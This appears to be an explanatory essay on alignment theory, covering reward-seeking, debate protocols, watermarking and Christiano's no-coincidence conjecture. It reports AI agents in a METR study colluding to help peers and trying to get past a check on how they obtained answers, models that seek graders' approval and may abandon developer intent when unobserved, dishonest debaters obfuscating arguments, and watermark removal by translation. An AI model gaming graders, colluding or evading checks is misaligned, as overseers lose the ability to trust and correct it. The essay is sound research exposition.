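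The comparison with AIXI fits less well in other respects. An AIXI-like agent seeks reward completely and in every situation, whereas Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that varies in degree and can differ between, for example, ordinary conversation and coding. Their definition also covers models that seek a grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. No one could have predicted from the AIXI results how the tendency would grow during training, since an AIXI agent has its goal from the start.

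Some of the agents that METR studied also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own reward would take that risk only if it had nothing to lose. This was sometimes true, because recruiters among the agents looked for others that were running out of budget or expected to be disqualified. But METR also found a general inclination to help "peers". The agents spent much of their effort trying to get past a check on how they had obtained their answers, which OpenAI had never implemented. An ideal agent could make the same mistake if its evidence was misleading.

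The remedies have been harder to transfer than the warning. Hibbard's solution requires a designer to define a goal in terms of the agent's model of the world. A language model's picture of the world is spread over billions of numbers that nobody designed, so a designer has no obvious way to define a goal in terms of it.

### Debate as a proof system

Another group of theorists assumed that AI systems would try to win whatever game they were trained on, and looked for a game in which the best way to win is to tell the truth. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person then picks one winner, the system that said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

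Irving and his co-authors supported the proposal with an analogy to complexity theory, in which a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human judge and the debaters have unlimited computing power. The class of questions that perfect play can settle grows with the number of statements:

| Statements before the judge decides | Problems that perfect play can solve | Comparable way of training AI |
|---|---|---|
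| None | P | Learning from correct answers |
| One | NP | Reinforcement learning with a single system |
| Two | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | A game with two rounds |
| Any fixed number n | Level n of the polynomial hierarchy | A game with n rounds |
| A number polynomial in the length of the question | PSPACE | A game with a variable number of rounds |

The last row follows from the textbook fact that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula that alternates "there exists" and "for all" polynomially many times. Two players can take turns choosing the values of its variables.

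Their main example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are really six. She has to give a count for each half, and says four for 0 to 7 and three for 8 to 15. Bob knows the second count is wrong and challenges it. Alice then has to split that range, and says one for 8 to 11 and two for 12 to 15. Bob challenges the second count again. After two more splits, Alice has to claim that a single number, such as 15, is prime, and the judge can check this. Numbers of up to 100 bits would give 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, but the debate would need only 100 splits and one primality test.

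This resembles the sum-check protocol, which led to IP = PSPACE, but the judge needs no random numbers or polynomials because the opponent finds the lie. If Alice gives the right count at the start, Bob cannot win.

Irving and colleagues stressed that these arguments are "analogies only", and listed many reasons why debate could fail with people as judges, such as people's tendency to accept arguments for what they already believe. Splitting a long process in half also fails when the process involves chance, because a liar can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely. In their one experiment, a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image of a handwritten digit was right 59.4% of the time, and 88.9% of the time when two competing programs chose the pixels.

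### Honest debaters with limited time

In the 2018 theorem, even the honest debater may need exponential time. A real AI system could therefore have the correct answer and still lose because it cannot carry out the winning strategy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest side to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

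Brown-Cohen and his co-authors treated human judgement as an oracle, since it has no known formula. IP = PSPACE fails relative to some oracles, so a method that relies on a single prover's algebra cannot simply be carried over, but competition between two provers still works. For example, one AI system drafts a long contract and writes out its reasoning for every clause. A second system checks the reasoning and points to a step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. If a task takes T steps, the honest debater needs about T log T steps, and the number of human judgements stays the same regardless of T. They extended the result to human judgements that vary at random, and checked the main theorem for that case in Lean.

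The drawback is that the first system has to write out an argument that careful people could check in full. Recursive debate, in which the debaters examine only the disputed part in more detail, avoids this requirement but has a serious weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after seeing it in experiments. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims that are too hard for either side to check. If Alice makes an argument with 100 steps, Bob may know that one of them must be false without knowing which, and challenging a step at random exposes the error only 1% of the time.

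Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob does not have to find the false step:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a probability and argues that it is too high or too low. The debate then continues with that subclaim.

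In the example, Bob can give each step a probability of 99%. These figures imply that, on average, one of the 100 steps is false, and the argument fails if any step is false. Alice doesn't know which step is false either, so she can't show that any particular figure is wrong. The theorem guarantees that Bob can find suitable probabilities without much more computation than Alice uses.

An honest Alice can also lose under these rules. If all 100 steps are true, each of Bob's figures is off by only one percentage point, which may be too little for her to win. The theorem therefore guarantees her a win only if she can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the subclaims shift slightly. An argument that needs only 60 of its 100 steps to be true would be stable. Without a stable argument, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true.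 Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but the stability requirement could exclude much of mathematics and engineering, where a single wrong step often ruins the result.

The first version of the paper incorrectly defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, and its main theorem was wrong. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error, and became co-authors. Chen had earlier corrected the two oracle separations for BQP described above.

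### How much the judge has to read

Human attention is limited, so theorists also asked how much of a debate the judge needs to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) defined a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict. They proved that a judge who reads on the order of log n bits, for an input of n bits, can settle every problem in PSPACE, including those that need advice that depends only on the input's length, and no others.

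In their method for a problem that a circuit of s logic gates can solve, Alice writes down the value at every gate. Bob either accepts the result or names a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge then reads that gate's value, its two inputs and its name, which takes log₂ s bits. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits in total.

The same formula links debate to one of the hardest questions in complexity theory, which is how many gates a circuit needs to solve a problem in NP. If someone proved that a problem in NP needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits, then every circuit for that problem would need at least 8n gates. The best lower bound known for such problems is about 5n. A definition motivated by AI safety therefore gives complexity theorists a new way to approach an old problem, even if no one ever uses debate to train AI. Mario Szegedy, who helped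 to prove the PCP theorem, co-wrote the paper.

It is less clear what the result means for people. A bit is a fair unit of work for a machine, but a person reading one sentence of a technical argument may first need to understand many others. Experimental evidence is also thin. A July 2026 revision of the paper on prover-estimator debate cites three experiments from 2023 and 2024 and describes their results as "some positive signs" that debate leads to more accurate judgements on standard sets of questions. All three predate the prover-estimator protocol, so they could not test it.

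### Known laws and guessed models

Deutsch, Bernstein and Vazirani could derive their model of a quantum computer from laws that physicists had agreed on for decades, and later designs for very different machines led to the same complexity class, BQP. Theorists who studied future AI had no such laws, and small changes to their models could reverse their conclusions. For example, an agent that maximises a reward signal will wirehead, but Hibbard's agent, whose goal is defined on its model of the world, will not. Theorists had to guess what kind of system engineers would build to know which result mattered.

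The guess was partly right. Muehlhauser and Hibbard expected that future systems, unlike most in 2014, would learn their own models of the world, and language models do. But language models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote, which the AIXI-based papers did not consider. These models may have picked up ideas about graders, and perhaps the inclination to help one another, from that text or from later training.

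The theorems about debate depend less on such guesses. They hold for any two players with enough computing power, however those players work inside, much as the √N limit on search holds for any quantum computer. They do make assumptions about the judge and the training process. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why training two systems against each other should lead to the best strategies. Both systems might become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to the next opponent that lies.

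It is also hard to say what a debate should establish. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, based on an October 2025 talk, Aaronson points out that theorems like IP = PSPACE require a mathematical statement to verify. Nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" as such a statement, and Aaronson suspects that doing so is most of the problem. Treating human judgement as an oracle avoids the need for a formula, because a correct answer is then one that people would accept after checking every step very carefully. This works for a contract or a piece of software, but it helps little if people would be wrong even after long reflection.

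The evidence on reward-seeking raises a further difficulty for debate. Debate relies on players wanting to win, so a reward-seeking model fits the assumptions of its theorems, but those theorems cover only what happens inside the game. In the 2018 proposal, a trained system can answer without a debate, and in the 2023 version, a debate still takes place but no person judges it. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may stop following its developers' intentions once no grader is present, or once the grader can no longer affect anything the model wants.

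### Did language models make the early theory obsolete?

Some critics think that little of the early work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, is worth keeping. *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, by the writer Guzey, compares the field's early years to alchemy and calls most of its history "likely irrelevant". In Guzey's view, researchers had no practical problems or benchmarks on which to show progress. The first paper to impress Guzey, by Collin Burns and colleagues, used the internals of real language models to find which statements they treat as true, without any human-labelled examples. Guzey advises newcomers to think for themselves before they read the older literature.

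The history of reward-seeking partly supports this. The AIXI-based papers identified a real problem about 15 years early, so they were not irrelevant, but they offered no way to measure it. The method of Højmark and colleagues depends on changing a model's beliefs by training it on documents, which was not possible with any system in 2011.

Formal theory also contributed little to the progress of AI itself. *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI* (2026), a workshop for theoretical computer scientists, acknowledges that recent advances in generative AI have "largely proceeded without engaging" with the foundations of their field. One idea from theory did at least provide inspiration. Aaronson recalls that in 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the company's approach in terms of compression. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well.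 The shortest possible description of a text is uncomputable, but a large neural network might come close enough, and would have to model the world behind the text to do so. AIXI's preference for short programs rests on the same idea. Theorists had discussed this idea for years as a thought experiment, and Aaronson regrets that none of them acted on it.

Aaronson nevertheless defends foundational work. He describes progress in alignment as "almost entirely empirical", and the danger is that methods found by trial and error will stop working on systems much more capable than those they were tested on. His own best-known contribution shows what theory can do when the model is not a guess. A language model writes by choosing each word, or part of a word, at random from a list of probabilities. In 2022, while working at OpenAI, Aaronson proposed a way to hide a watermark in these choices:

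1. For each possible next word, a secret key and the preceding words produce a number r between 0 and 1 that looks random.
2. The program picks the word with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that word.
3. Someone with the key can later recalculate the numbers. For the words in a watermarked text, they are closer to 1 than chance would explain.

The watermark leaves each word's usual probability unchanged, so the quality of the text does not suffer. OpenAI never used it, partly because it feared losing customers, but Google DeepMind has built something very similar into Gemini. Translating the text into another language and back can remove the watermark.

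Other theorists are looking for exact questions about neural networks themselves. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, asked about a network that takes 2n bits as input and produces n numbers. If its weights are random, each input has a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of making all n outputs negative. For n = 10, about a thousand of the roughly one million inputs should do this, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if none did. Christiano conjectures that such a coincidence always has a reason, in the sense that there is a short proof that the network is not a typical random one.

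The all-negative output stands for a catastrophic action, so the conjecture is about whether people could ever confirm, by studying a network's weights, that it will never take one. Aaronson doubts the conjecture, and expects that the reason a network never takes such an action could be hopelessly obscure. He and the student John Dunbar have worked out which random networks the question makes sense for. In some designs, a random network gives nearly the same output for every input, so there is nothing to explain. They proved that in very wide networks, outputs for different inputs quickly become uncorrelated exactly when the function each neuron applies averages zero on normally distributed inputs. Such networks avoid the problem in this one important respect. The widely used ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this test unless one subtracts a constant from it.

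By June 2026, such questions had reached STOC, one of the main annual conferences in theoretical computer science. STOC's *Workshops* (2026) lists the workshop on trustworthy AI, a session on understanding large language models and a full day on whether AI can do theory. The trustworthy AI workshop's organisers wanted to show that cryptography, statistics and voting theory already provide practical tools, for example for detecting AI-generated text or accounting for people's differing preferences. Most of these topics concern systems that already exist. In a speech at the conference, Aaronson recalled that OpenAI had hired him in 2022 to find out how theoretical computer science could make AI safe, and said the problem was still open.

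Aaronson would also like theorems about how a trained model behaves in situations unlike its training. In the 1980s, theorists explained why a program that has learned from examples can handle new examples of the same kind, but they have no comparable explanation for examples of a different kind. Any model that a reputable company releases will have generated text during testing saying that it wants to be helpful and honest, but no existing theorem shows whether it will still act that way after its release.
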